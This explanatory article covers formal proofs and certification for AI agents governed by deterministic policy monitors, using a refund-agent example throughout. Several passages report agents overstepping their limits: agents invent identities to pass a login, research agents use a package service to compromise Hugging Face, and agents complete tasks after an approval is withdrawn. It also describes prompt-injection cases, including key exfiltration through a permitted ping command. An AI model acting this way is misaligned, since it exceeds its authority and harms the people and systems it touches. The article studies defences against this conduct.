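# Formal proof of compliance for AI agents with deterministic controls, and what certification would require

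## Agents, deterministic controls, and the claims made about them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues note in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) that agents are already used in software engineering, healthcare, customer service and driving. Some actions they can take there, such as making an unauthorised payment, may be impossible to undo.

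One way to limit the damage is to put a deterministic control between the model and its tools. The control is ordinary code that checks every proposed action against written rules before anything happens, and it always gives the same decision for the same inputs. This code is so much simpler than a language model that people can prove theorems about it. A company might then hope that an outside assessor will certify that its agent complies with the rules. Whether the theorem and the certificate mean what a buyer thinks they mean depends on things outside the code: how engineers connected the control to the agent, where its facts come from, and whether its rules were the right ones.

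### How an agent acts

A language model takes in text and puts out text. It cannot move money or send an email itself, so it relies on a program around it, which engineers call the orchestrator. The two work in a loop. The orchestrator sends the model its standing instructions (the prompt), the conversation so far and a list of available tools. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request that names one tool and gives its arguments. The orchestrator runs the tool's code and adds the result to the text the model receives on the next round. The model then proposes another call or writes a final answer. The sequence of actions and results in one run is the trace.

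AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a blog post from Amazon's cloud-computing arm about a service it sells, places the control after the model proposes a tool call and before the tool runs. The stated reason is that the model can affect the outside world only through the orchestrator.

An online shop might let an agent handle complaints, with tools to read a customer record, issue a refund and send an email. The shop has two rules. A refund above £200 needs a manager's approval, and no email may carry customer data outside the company. A customer writes that her £240 coffee machine arrived broken. The agent reads her record, proposes a £240 refund and, once the money has been sent, proposes an email to tell her so. The refund needs approval. It is less clear whether the rules allow the email, because the second rule, read literally, bars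 the agent even from quoting the customer's own address back to her. The question of whether the shop wants that usually comes up only when somebody has to write the rule as code.

### Rules in the prompt and rules outside the model

The shop could put both rules in the prompt, telling the model not to refund more than £200 without approval and not to email customer data to outsiders. Compliance then depends on the model applying each rule correctly before every call. The model may misapply a rule. Prompt injection may also cause it to break one, when somebody plants text in a message or document and the model treats that text as an instruction. A crude example is a complaint that ends with "the manager has already approved this". *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) calls prompt rules a best-effort heuristic, with no formal guarantee that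 the agent will comply.

Or the shop could enforce the rules with a reference monitor, a component that checks every proposed action against the policy and allows or blocks it before it takes effect. The policy is a set of formal rules defining which actions are allowed in which circumstances. The term "reference monitor" comes from 1970s computer security, where James Anderson required that such a component be impossible to bypass or tamper with, and small enough to check. When the agent proposes the £240 refund, the monitor looks for a matching approval in the shop's records, finds none, and blocks the refund and returns a refusal to the model, even if the model had inferred that the manager agreed.

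In Datalog, the database query language that Palumbo and colleagues use for policies, the shop's two rules come out roughly like this:

```
Deny(a) :- Refund(a), Above200(a), not HasApproval(a).
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The first line denies an action if it is a refund, it exceeds £200 and no approval for it is on file. The second denies any email to an outside recipient that carries customer data. The two lines need quite different facts. For the refund, the monitor needs the amount in the call and one record. For the email, it needs the history of the run, since an innocent-looking message may repeat something that the agent read five steps earlier. (The email rule that Palumbo and colleagues give as their own example is laxer: it blocks a sensitive email only if untrusted text has also influenced it.)

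*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) provides some evidence on the difference between the two placements. It used a benchmark that simulates an airline's service desk. The airline's policy is in a document that the model must follow, while the tools carry out any well-formed request, even a forbidden one. With a small OpenAI model, gpt-4o-mini, 78% of the failures left the database in a wrong state without any tool reporting an error, so an operator reading the transcript would have seen a completed task. Reddy and colleagues then added four "gates", short Python checks that read the database and accept or reject each proposed change. Success over 250 runs rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second batch of 750 runs showed nearly the same gain. With the stronger gpt-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but that batch was not repeated and the confidence interval for the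 gain starts just above zero.

Neither model is current. One gate, on cancellations, produced almost all of the gain, and another was right only 5% of the times it fired. Gates added little on a retail version of the task, where the tools already checked their own preconditions. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that a model with its rules in the prompt breaks some of them unnoticed, but much weaker evidence that gates make for a good agent, since gpt-4o-mini with gates still failed more than half the time.

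A control is deterministic if the same recorded inputs and the same version of the control always produce the same decision. Given the same call, approval record and policy version a year later, the monitor returns the same answer, so an investigator can replay its decision on any disputed refund. This makes decisions repeatable but not necessarily correct, because a monitor with a mistaken rule will repeat the mistake.

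### Four different claims

Suppose a vendor tells the shop that its agent's refunds are "under control". The shop could take this to mean that a control exists, that it follows its policy, that it always applies, or that it is enough.

The vendor can easily show that the monitor exists by pointing to its code and the £200 limit in the policy file, then running a demonstration in which the monitor rejects a £240 refund. But the vendor could show all of this even if the monitor never checked refunds in euros.

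A control follows its policy if, for every possible call and every possible state of the records, the monitor makes the decision that the policy prescribes. Of the claims made about these controls, this one is the best suited to mathematics, because a proof can cover every case while a demonstration covers only a handful. *Agenra* (2026) uses this approach in an authorisation language for agents. A core written in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof checker, decides on each call, and the core's functions come with proofs.

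Such a proof does not show whether the policy matches what anyone intended. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a documentation page for the company's policy language, accidentally illustrates this. It states a requirement that refunds be "limited to $500 or less" but offers a policy that permits only amounts below $500. A monitor that enforces this policy correctly will refuse a refund of exactly $500, even though the requirement allows it.

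Whether a control always applies depends on the whole installation. Every relevant action must pass through the reference monitor before it takes effect, a condition security engineers call complete mediation. Suppose a developer gives the refund agent a fourth tool, which runs scripts on a machine that also stores the payment system's password. The monitor is still correct, but the agent can now pay out without it. AWS promises enforcement only for tool traffic that goes through its gateway, so the customer has to make sure there is no other route. The guarantee also depends on what happens when the control breaks. The gates used by Reddy and colleagues fail open, meaning that if a gate crashes, the call goes ahead. That is reasonable in a benchmark, where the experimenters did not want faulty gates to block good actions, but it would be a bad choice for a payment system.

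*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) traces a much larger failure to the same cause. OpenAI had restricted the direct network connections of agents in internal training and evaluation runs, but the agents could still reach the internet indirectly, through a shared service for downloading software packages that could send requests on their behalf. They used this access to compromise systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

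A monitor that sees every action can still make wrong decisions if it receives false facts about those actions. Besides mediation, Palumbo and colleagues therefore require what amounts to faithful observation, meaning that the facts given to the monitor must correctly describe what is happening. If someone forges an approval in the shop's database, the monitor applies its rule correctly and allows the refund. In a similar case in *Agenra*, a compromised directory returns the wrong address while the monitor correctly follows its lookup rule. The trusted computing base is all the hardware, software and configuration that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. In the shop, it includes the approval database and whoever administers it.

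A control is sufficient if, working exactly as specified, it reduces the relevant harm to an acceptable level. A fraudster who talks the agent into forty refunds of £195 gets £7,800 without breaking any rule. A theorem about the monitor cannot prevent this, and Palumbo and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover unsafe actions that the policy permits. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but it exempted `ping`, a harmless-looking network test. In an attack that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses, an instruction hidden in a code file led the agent to read secret keys and use the permitted `ping` command to leak them inside the web address it looks up.

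A control can also fall short by stopping agents from doing useful work. In one study that Dantas and colleagues review, enforcement blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. The agents found other unsafe routes, such as inventing user identities to get past a login check. This is a single study of transactional agents, and Dantas and colleagues say it needs independent replication.

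### Who checks, and for whom

Four terms for checking correspond loosely to these claims, and people confuse them about as often. Verification means establishing that something meets its specification, for example that the monitor refuses every refund above £200 that lacks an approval. Validation means establishing that the specification serves its purpose, for example that a £200 threshold keeps losses tolerable. In an audit, an independent examiner compares evidence such as code, logs and settings with stated criteria and reports the result. Certification is an assessor's formal statement that a defined system meets defined requirements, within a stated scope and period. Information security schemes already offer this kind of certification. Research papers mostly deal with verification, often in a narrow form. Dantas and colleagues, for example, treat the task as deciding whether an agent's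 plan satisfies a given safety property, which is a requirement that some bad thing never happens.

The shop buying the agent wants to know that it will not give the shop's money away, but the shop usually cannot read the vendor's code. The shop's insurer has to estimate how often losses occur and how large they get. A proof that the monitor follows its policy helps little with that estimate unless the other claims also hold. A data protection regulator would care more about the email rule, and after a leak would want to know which version of the policy let the message through. Vendors have noticed the demand, and AWS advertises its policy language partly by saying that auditors without a technical background can read it.

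### How common deterministic enforcement is

In research, deterministic control outside the model is close to the default. *ConfGuard* (2026), a paper on agents for machine maintenance, calls it the dominant defence pattern. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends deterministic controls wherever a security property can be expressed outside the model. Its examples include transaction limits and human approval for irreversible operations, much like the shop's refund rule. The evidence is less favourable for the email rule. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) compares the main defences outside the model and finds that their gates are deterministic where it matters, but that most of them handle information leaks poorly.

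The evidence for these claims is thin. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies, ten of which concern enforcement, and seven of those ten cover methods that act while the agent is running. They rate runtime monitoring as the most mature approach to enforcement, although its guarantees extend only one or a few steps ahead. They also give the lowest grade of certainty to seven of the field's nine principal claims.

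The best count for products comes from *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026), which covers 59 papers, 21 production systems and 26 security plugins as of April 2026. It sorts the mechanisms that involve a human into five categories.

| Mechanism | Papers | Products (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| Setting boundaries (folders, networks, tools the agent may use) | 4 | 16 |
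| Approving individual actions at runtime | 5 | 15 |
| Writing a policy | 13 | 14 |
| Labelling data or tools as trusted or untrusted | 8 | 0 |
| Checking actions against the user's original request | 5 | 0 |

A written policy may bind the agent or only advise it, so none of these rows counts deterministic enforcement. Wang and colleagues therefore also coded how each policy takes effect. Five of the 14 policy layers in products rely on the model to obey text in its prompt, while none of the 13 academic proposals do. Wang and colleagues report that seven of those proposals use deterministic engines, which apply the policy without calling a model, although they name eight. Among products, Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw, Gemini CLI and Copilot CLI have such engines. In a few others, including Windsurf and Amazon's Bedrock, the operating system or the cloud platform enforces the policy.

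These numbers are rough. The 14 product layers in the detailed table belong to only 11 products, so the figure of 14 out of 21 may count some products more than once. Wang and colleagues worked from public documentation and left out defences that involve no human, so they probably understate automatic enforcement. Their main pattern does not depend on the exact counts, though. Ordinary users write policies in plain language that a model is supposed to obey, while developers and administrators write configuration files or code that an engine enforces. The same product often has both. Claude Code reads instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md, which the model may not follow, and it also has a blocklist that applies whatever the model decides. A customer who hears that such an agent "has a rule" against something still has to find out whether the rule is an instruction to the model or is enforced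 automatically.

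## Which parts of the agent must be deterministic

A vendor who calls an agent deterministic may mean that the model is repeatable (the same prompt always produces the same output), that the reference monitor is deterministic (the same call, facts and policy version always produce the same decision), or that a run is replayable (someone with the record can step through everything the agent did). A compliance proof needs a deterministic monitor but not a repeatable model, which is hard to build and slow to run.

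### Why temperature zero is not enough

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every possible token, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice of token is. The output for the same input often varies even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the highest-scoring token and should therefore produce the same text every time.

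Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces the nondeterminism to rounding. Computers store fractions with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the sum. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

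This would be harmless if the workload never changed, because the chip adds in the same order for identical workloads. But a server processes many customers' requests in a batch, and its software chooses an order of additions to suit the batch's size, which depends on how busy the server is. Other customers' requests can therefore change the last digits of one customer's scores. If two tokens are almost tied, that change can affect which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token.

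The lab gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 answers put Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". The lab then rewrote the operations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The fix slowed the model down. In a test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one.

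Faster versions followed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, an open-source model server, but still recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. On a shared server, one request that needs a repeatable answer can also slow the others. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), one such request in a batch of eleven cut the whole batch's throughput by 56%. In *CoRun* (2026), Zhao, Yang and colleagues instead padded every batch to a fixed size while the model generated its answers, which gave 15–324% more throughput than a batch-invariant mode. The padding helps only on a busy server, because otherwise most of the work goes into empty slots.

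It is also hard to tell whether such a mode works. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, require the scores to match bit for bit at every output position, however the server schedules the work. They tested four "deterministic" configurations of SGLang and vLLM, another serving program. Three of the four matched in every comparison with the model Llama 3.1-8B, but all four produced mismatches in every category of test with Gemma3-4B. A mismatch in the last bits can, however, leave every word of the output unchanged. They then built an engine with machine-checked proofs of repeatability, and it matched in all 5,488 comparisons. The engine is slower than the ordinary modes of both programs, and its guarantee does not carry over to a different chip or compiler version.

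### Why the proof can ignore the model

For the shop's refund rule, the statement to prove is roughly that, for every possible refund call and every possible state of the approval records, the monitor allows the call only if the amount is at most £200 or a matching approval is on file. Because the statement covers every possible call, the proof applies however the model chooses its calls. If the model responds to the same complaint with a £240 refund on Monday and a £195 refund on Tuesday, the proof covers both, as well as anything the model proposes after a successful prompt injection. A repeatable model would propose a narrower range of calls, but the proof does not depend on that.

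Repeatability also doesn't make a model compliant. If a repeatable model answers a complaint by issuing an unapproved £240 refund, it will issue that refund every time it receives the same complaint. Qin and colleagues give the extreme example of an engine that scores every token zero, which is perfectly deterministic but useless.

A monitor does not have to be deterministic to block every forbidden refund. It could refuse some permitted refunds at random and still never allow a forbidden one. But vendors usually make the stronger claim that the monitor makes the decision the policy prescribes, which requires the monitor to be deterministic.

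In the airline experiment by Reddy and colleagues, deterministic gates made an erratic agent more consistent. When a gate rejects a call, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. The agent ran on gpt-4o-mini at temperature zero and attempted each of 50 tasks five times. The gates raised its average success rate, and they raised the share of tasks it solved on all five attempts from 8% to 26%. Some of the inconsistency may have come from the simulated customer, which was also a language model.

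Most of the gain in average success came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, while the change on the other 24 was within the noise. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with gates handled it correctly in all 16 attempts, compared with at most one in 16 without gates, because the gate used the booking record rather than the customer's claims.

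The gates also failed in several ways. In one task the agent kept hitting the same rejection and failed all five attempts. In a test of five candidate gates, removing any one except the cancellation gate slightly raised the success rate. This was true even of a gate that had been right all nine times it fired, so a correct block doesn't necessarily help the agent complete the task. On the retail tasks, where the gates were largely redundant, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%. That drop is within the noise, but Reddy and colleagues attribute most of it to a bug that blocked corrected retries. On a general benchmark of tool calling, their gate never fired in 200 tasks.

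They wrote the airline gates from the policy and tested them on the same tasks throughout. They did not test whether a more forceful prompt would have worked as well. The result probably carries over to other settings where tools accept forbidden calls and compliance with a rule can be determined from the database, but the airline setting is the only such setting they tested.

### What repeatable models and replayable runs add

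A repeatable model makes testing easier. If an agent leaks customer data in a test, an engineer can change the prompt and run the same test again to see whether the change fixed the leak. If the model varies between runs, the leak might not recur the second time just by chance.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues, however, that safety tests that examine a single deterministic output systematically underestimate risk. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of giving a harmful answer to some prompt at its normal temperature. A test at temperature zero may show only the most likely answer, which is harmless, however often it is repeated. In use at normal temperature, the agent will give the harmful answer about once in every twenty times it receives that prompt. A better test samples many answers, each with a recorded random seed. SGLang's deterministic mode supports this by accepting a seed for each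 request.

Replay is meant to reconstruct what happened, which does not require a repeatable model. If the record contains every model output and tool result, an investigator can go through the run without calling the model again. If the tool results are missing, a repeatable model is little help, because the agent would be reading a database that has since changed. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) therefore separates a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools again, from a controlled replay, in which it receives frozen responses. A controlled replay also needs a rule for handling requests that the record does not cover.

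Khatchadourian analysed 2,957 recorded runs of agents on synthetic financial tasks. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, handled each of 50 data problems three times. It reached the same decision in all three runs on 84% of the cases, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. In one case, a trade with a negative price, all three runs ended in "quarantine" but only one called the tool that escalates the problem to a human. A firm whose policy requires escalation would miss that difference if it compared only the final decisions.

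The experiment's logging program also had a fault. It rewrote the logs with empty tool outputs when an agent's decisions on a case varied, so the evidence was missing for the cases that most needed explaining.

Engineers can make runs more uniform without changing the model. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (2026) added a check that rejects badly formed plans before the agent calls any tool, and all four of its test settings then reached perfect measured reproducibility. Such a result doesn't rule out variation, because repeated runs can miss a less common answer. Khatchadourian calculates that a system that gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time will give identical answers in 73% of three-run tests and 43% of eight-run tests.

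### Where chance gets back into the control

A monitor can stop being deterministic even though its rule engine is ordinary code, most obviously when a rule consults a model. The shop's email rule depends on whether a message contains customer data, and an engineer may use a language model or a classifier to decide that. The batching problem then affects the control itself, so the same email might pass at 3 a.m. and fail at noon. Reddy and colleagues exclude model calls from their gates partly for this reason. An engineer can keep the classifier and make the monitor's decision repeatable by recording the classifier's answer and treating it as an input to the monitor. But the theorem then covers only emails that the classifier labelled correctly, and only testing can show how many those are.

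Clocks cause a similar problem. If the monitor allows a refund under an approval that expires at 17:00, it will refuse the same refund in a replay a year later unless the record includes the original time.

Concurrent actions can exceed a limit even when each decision is correct for the data it used. Suppose the shop caps refunds at £1,000 a day and has already paid out £900. Two refund requests of £90 arrive together, and two copies of the monitor each read a total of £900 and allow one, so the shop pays out £1,080. Whether this happens depends on a few milliseconds of timing.

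Finally, outside data can change after the monitor has read it. This problem is the hardest to fix inside the monitor, because the change may come after the monitor has finished running.

### An approval withdrawn before the refund

The manager approves the £240 refund for the broken coffee machine. The agent proposes the refund, and the monitor finds the approval and allows the call. The manager then learns that a colleague has already sent the customer a new machine, and withdraws the approval. A second later, the payment service pays the refund. The monitor's decision was correct when it was made, and a replay would confirm it, but the shop has made a payment that was no longer authorised. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use failure. A second check just before the payment would shorten the gap between check and payment but not eliminate it.

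*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes commit-time authorization, in which the service that makes a change permanent must check the authority for it in the same indivisible step as the change. At the moment the shop pays a refund, an approval for exactly that refund must still be in force, the facts behind the approval must still hold, any steps it depends on must be complete, and nobody may have cancelled the task.

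All of this must be true of a single approval. Suppose the manager approved a refund on the first version of the complaint, the customer edited the complaint, and the manager approved the new version but then withdrew that second approval. A monitor that checks separately for a live approval and for one that matches the current complaint would find both and pay the refund, because the first approval is still live and the second matches.

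If approvals and payments are in one database, an ordinary transaction can do the check and the payment together. If they belong to separate services, Santos-Grueiro has the approval service issue a short-lived reservation that can be used once, for this exact refund. The payment service uses up the reservation in the same step as it makes the payment. The weakness is that a reservation stays valid even if the approval behind it is withdrawn. If reservations last for a time τ and each service's clock is within ε of a common time, the payment can happen up to τ + 2ε after the reservation was issued. With a lifetime of one second and clocks accurate to 5 milliseconds, that is 1.01 seconds. This guarantees only that the refund was authorized about a second before the payment, which a shop can probably accept but should know about.

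Santos-Grueiro proved in Lean that if no write bypasses the protected service and every commit is one indivisible step, every action has a valid justification at the moment it is committed. The proof treats the agent as untrusted and allows approvals to disappear at any point between steps. It covers a model of the system, not the Python services that implement it.

In the accompanying experiments, five models were given 18 tasks and a prompt that permitted changes only while the approval and its conditions held. Partway through, the approval or one of its conditions changed. With no signal of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task without authority in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30 of 36. After an explicit notice, these figures fell to one and zero, but two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 4 31B, still went ahead in 15 and 10 runs. No unauthorised change got past the protected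 service, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the results were judged by the same rule that the service enforced.

A more informative test used separate approval and ticket services, and withdrew the approval after an initial check had succeeded. Two defences that reread the approval before writing each let the change through in all 15 runs, while the reservation design stopped it in all 15. The extra evidence checks added less than a millisecond on average to an operation of about 50 milliseconds. A larger drawback appeared when sixteen workers tried to change the same record at once. Only one succeeded, because its write made the other fifteen reservations out of date.

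Santos-Grueiro also collected 17 published security advisories about approvals in three agent products. In five of them, something changed between the approval and the action, such as the content of an approved script. In the other 12, the product carried out an action that the approval had never covered. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern one product, OpenClaw, so the sample does not show how common the problem is. The advisories do suggest that rechecking whether an approval is still live would miss many of these failures unless the service also compares the approval with the exact action it is about to take.

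## What a compliance proof states and how it is carried out

So far, the statement to prove about the refund agent is that the monitor allows a refund above £200 only if a matching approval is on file. This covers each decision separately, but a monitor that follows the rule perfectly can still allow two refunds on one approval. The shop cares about the combined effect of thousands of decisions, so a compliance theorem has to cover whole runs.

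### The theorem

A state is a snapshot of everything the rules depend on. For the refund rule, that means the approvals on file and the refunds paid so far. It does not include the model's weights, its prompt or the conversation. A transition, T(s, a), gives the state that results when action a takes effect in state s. A policy decision, D(s, a), is the monitor's answer, allow or deny, when the agent proposes a in state s. Together they define the monitored system M, in which a denied action changes nothing:

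```
M(s, a) = T(s, a)   if D(s, a) = allow
M(s, a) = s         if D(s, a) = deny
```

Let S₀ be the set of starting states that meet the assumptions, and F the set of forbidden states, in which the shop has broken its rule. The theorem is that for every starting state and every finite sequence of proposed actions, the monitored system never reaches a forbidden state:

```
for all s₀ in S₀, all n ≥ 0 and all actions a₁, ..., aₙ:
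    sₙ is not in F,   where sᵢ = M(sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ)
```

People also change the state between the agent's calls, for example when a manager files an approval. A full version of the theorem includes these changes in the sequence, although they do not pass through the monitor.

Testing cannot establish such a theorem. Even an agent with only ten possible calls has 10²⁰ different runs of twenty calls. Induction covers runs of every length with three checks on an invariant, a statement Inv about the state:

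```
Start:  every state in S₀ satisfies Inv
Step:   if s satisfies Inv, so does the next state, whatever happens
Goal:   no state that satisfies Inv is in F
```

If all three succeed, the invariant holds at the start, therefore after one action, therefore after two, and so on.

### Proving the approval rule

The shop requires each refund above £200 to have its own approval, for the same order and amount. Suppose the invariant is this requirement, and the monitor uses the earlier Datalog rule, which denies a large refund if no approval for it is on file. The shop starts with no refunds paid, so the invariant holds initially.

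For the inductive step, assume that the property holds in some state and that the agent proposes a refund. If the monitor denies the refund, nothing changes. If the refund is £200 or less, the list of large refunds stays the same. If the refund is larger and the monitor finds a matching approval, the new refund has an approval. But the proof requires the refund to have its *own* approval, and the step fails because an earlier refund may already have relied on this one.

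A failed step does not always mean that the system is wrong, since the invariant may simply be too weak. In this case there is a real counterexample, and it is only two calls long:

| Event | Approvals on file | Large refunds paid |
|---|---|---|
| Manager approves £240 for the coffee machine | no. 17 | none |
| Agent proposes £240, monitor allows it | no. 17 | £240 |
| Agent proposes £240 again, monitor allows it | no. 17 | £240, £240 |

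This can happen without an attacker if the payment service pays the first refund but times out before confirming it, and the agent receives an error and tries again. Both decisions follow the rule, but the shop has paid two refunds, £480 in total, for one broken coffee machine.

The repair is to make every approval usable only once. When the monitor allows a large refund, a single transition now pays it, records the approval's number beside it in the payment log and removes the approval from the open ones. Write O for the set of open approvals, L for the large refunds in the log, and m(r) for the approval number recorded beside refund r. The new invariant has three parts:

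```
Match:  for every r in L, approval m(r) is for r's order and amount
Own:    for any two different refunds r and q in L, m(r) ≠ m(q)
Spent:  for every r in L, m(r) is not in O
```

The shop only asked for Match and Own, but the induction step also needs Spent. Without it, the step would have to cover a state in which an approval is still open after a refund has used it, and the next refund could then break Own. The system never reaches such a state, but the proof has to establish that. Finding the extra condition is often the hard part of an induction proof.

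At the start L is empty, so all three parts hold. Now assume that they hold in some state, and consider everything that can happen next:

- The monitor denies a proposed refund. Nothing changes.
- The monitor allows a refund of £200 or less, or the agent reads a record or sends an email. L and O stay the same.
- The monitor allows a refund r above £200 under an open approval k. The monitor has checked that k fits the order and the amount, so Match holds. Because k was open, Spent guarantees that no earlier refund carries its number, so Own holds. The transition removes k from O, so Spent holds for r as well.
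- A manager files a new approval. Its number is new, so no refund in the log carries it, and Spent still holds.
- A manager withdraws an open approval. O shrinks, which cannot break any of the three parts.

The invariant therefore holds after every finite run. Match and Own together are the shop's rule, so the proof is complete.

The proof holds only if the shop meets three conditions. It must never reuse an approval number. Payment, log entry and removal must happen in one indivisible step, as in Santos-Grueiro's protected service, because otherwise two copies of the monitor could both find approval 17 open. The list of cases must also be complete, which it isn't if staff can pay refunds through another screen. The theorem does not cover harm that the shop left out of F, such as a large refund split into several small ones.

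Published agent monitors use a similar model. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, describe the monitored agent as a state machine whose state is the history of the run, with one function for the allow-or-deny verdict and another for the transition. They assume, as the refund proof does, that no action takes effect without passing the check. Before deployment, a solver searches for a combination of facts and verdict that is consistent with the policy but violates a stated security assertion:

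```
exists r, v:  Domain(r) and Policy(r, v) and not Assertion(r, v)
```

Here r is a record of the facts about one proposed call, and v is the verdict. Any solution the solver finds is a counterexample, and the policy needs repair. If no solution exists, every verdict satisfies the assertion.

But this formula contains no transition. It could establish that the shop's monitor never allows a large refund without an approval on file, but this is true even of the monitor that allows double payment. To catch double payment, somebody would have to add history to the record, such as whether an approval has already been used for a refund, and then show that the system keeps this fact up to date. In ActGov, a language model also fills in some of the facts, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. The solver's result holds for the record, which may not match what happened in the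 run.

### What a blocking monitor can enforce

The repaired system can satisfy the theorem and still fail to pay a customer. Suppose the bank rejects the transfer after the shop has used up the approval. The monitor then denies every retry, so the customer gets no money, but the invariant still holds. It would also hold if the monitor denied every call.

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) explains why blocking alone cannot fix this. Schneider considered monitors that observe a run step by step and stop it when the next step would break the policy. Such a monitor has only the steps so far to go on. To prevent a bad run it must intervene at some definite point, and it cannot know how the run would have continued from there. Intervening is right only if every possible continuation would break the policy as well. So a policy that this kind of monitor can enforce must have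 the following form, where σ is a run and σ[..i] is its first i steps:

```
if σ violates the policy, then for some i
    every continuation of σ[..i] violates it too
```

A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens. Schneider showed that monitors that only watch and block can enforce only safety properties. The rule that each large refund must have its own approval is a safety property, because any run that breaks it does so at a particular payment, and no later event can undo the violation.

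The rule "the shop eventually pays every valid refund" is outside the class. It is a liveness property, a requirement that something good eventually happens. However long a customer has waited, the shop might still pay tomorrow, so no finite record can prove a violation. Blocking an action also cannot make the shop pay. Rules that compare several runs, such as many rules about secrecy, are outside the class too.

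However, some safety properties can't be enforced. "The shop pays every valid refund within 14 days" is a safety property because any violation is detectable when day 14 ends. But a monitor that can only block events can't enforce it, because the violation happens when the deadline passes, and the monitor can't block the passing of time.

Monitors that can alter actions can enforce somewhat more rules. *Edit Automata* (Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker, 2005) studies monitors that can drop an action and let the run continue, as most agent monitors do, or insert actions of their own. Suppose the shop requires an entry in its accounts for every refund. A run that stops after the refund breaks this rule, but the agent could still have complied by writing the entry, so the rule is not a safety property. A monitor that can alter actions can enforce it by holding the refund until the agent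 proposes the entry, then releasing both.

While the monitor holds the refund, however, the agent has no result to work with and may give up or try again. The monitor also needs authority to send payments itself, which adds code that must be proved correct. If the agent never proposes a valid refund, the monitor would have to do the agent's job of finding out which customers deserve one and paying them.

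### Why the same proof is not available for the model

Proving that the model never proposes a forbidden refund would be simpler than using a monitor, but one obstacle is that no checker can decide compliance for every possible agent. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Given any program p, one can build an agent that runs p and, if p finishes, pays an unapproved refund. This agent complies with the rule exactly if p never finishes, so a checker that could decide compliance for every agent could also solve Turing's problem. Rice's theorem (1953) extends the result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute.

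This result rules out a single checker for all programs, but not a proof about one particular program, and the refund monitor now has such a proof. Nor does it rule out checking a language model, which performs a limited number of operations for each token on an input of limited length, so in principle somebody could try every input. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, however, there are about 10⁵¹⁷⁶ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens.

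In practice, the lack of a specification is a bigger problem. The model receives only text, so proving that it follows even a precise-looking rule, such as "Never propose a refund above £200 unless the manager has approved it", would require a formal definition of which texts contain a genuine approval. The definition would have to exclude a complaint that ends with "the manager has already approved this", in every wording and every language. The monitor avoids this problem by looking up the approval in a database.

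Even with a specification, current models are too large for the available methods. Tools for neural-network verification typically prove that small changes to one given input, such as slightly brighter pixels in a photograph, cannot change a classifier's answer. Guy Katz and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that this problem is NP-complete even for a simple and common type of network, so all known exact methods can take exponentially long in the worst case. In 2022, the field's annual competition included an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, while Qwen3-235B, the model in the Thinking Machines Lab experiment, has 235 billion. A proof for the refund agent would also have to cover all prompts, not just those close to a given one. By 2026, no such proof had appeared for a model of the size used in agents.

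### What AWS proved about Cedar

A monitor's designers can avoid Turing's undecidability result by writing the rules in a language too weak to express arbitrary programs. The best-documented industrial example is Cedar, an open-source language for access rules that AWS developed and uses in its own services. Cedar has no general loops, so every evaluation finishes and a solver can answer questions about policies exactly (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, *Cedar*, 2024).

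A Cedar policy either permits or forbids something. When an application wants a decision, it sends a request that consists of a principal (who is asking), an action, a resource and a context with further facts. The shop's refund rule could look like this:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"Refund", resource)
when { context.amount <= 200 };

permit (principal, action == Action::"Refund", resource)
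when {
  context has approval &&
  context.approval.status == "open" &&
  context.approval.order == resource &&
  context.approval.amount == context.amount
};
```

Cedar's authorizer allows a request if at least one permit policy applies and no forbid policy does. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, explain how the team established that it really works this way. They wrote a simple model of Cedar in Lean and proved seven properties of it:

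- If any forbid policy applies, the authorizer denies the request.
- If no permit policy applies, the authorizer denies the request.
- If the authorizer allows a request, some permit policy applied.
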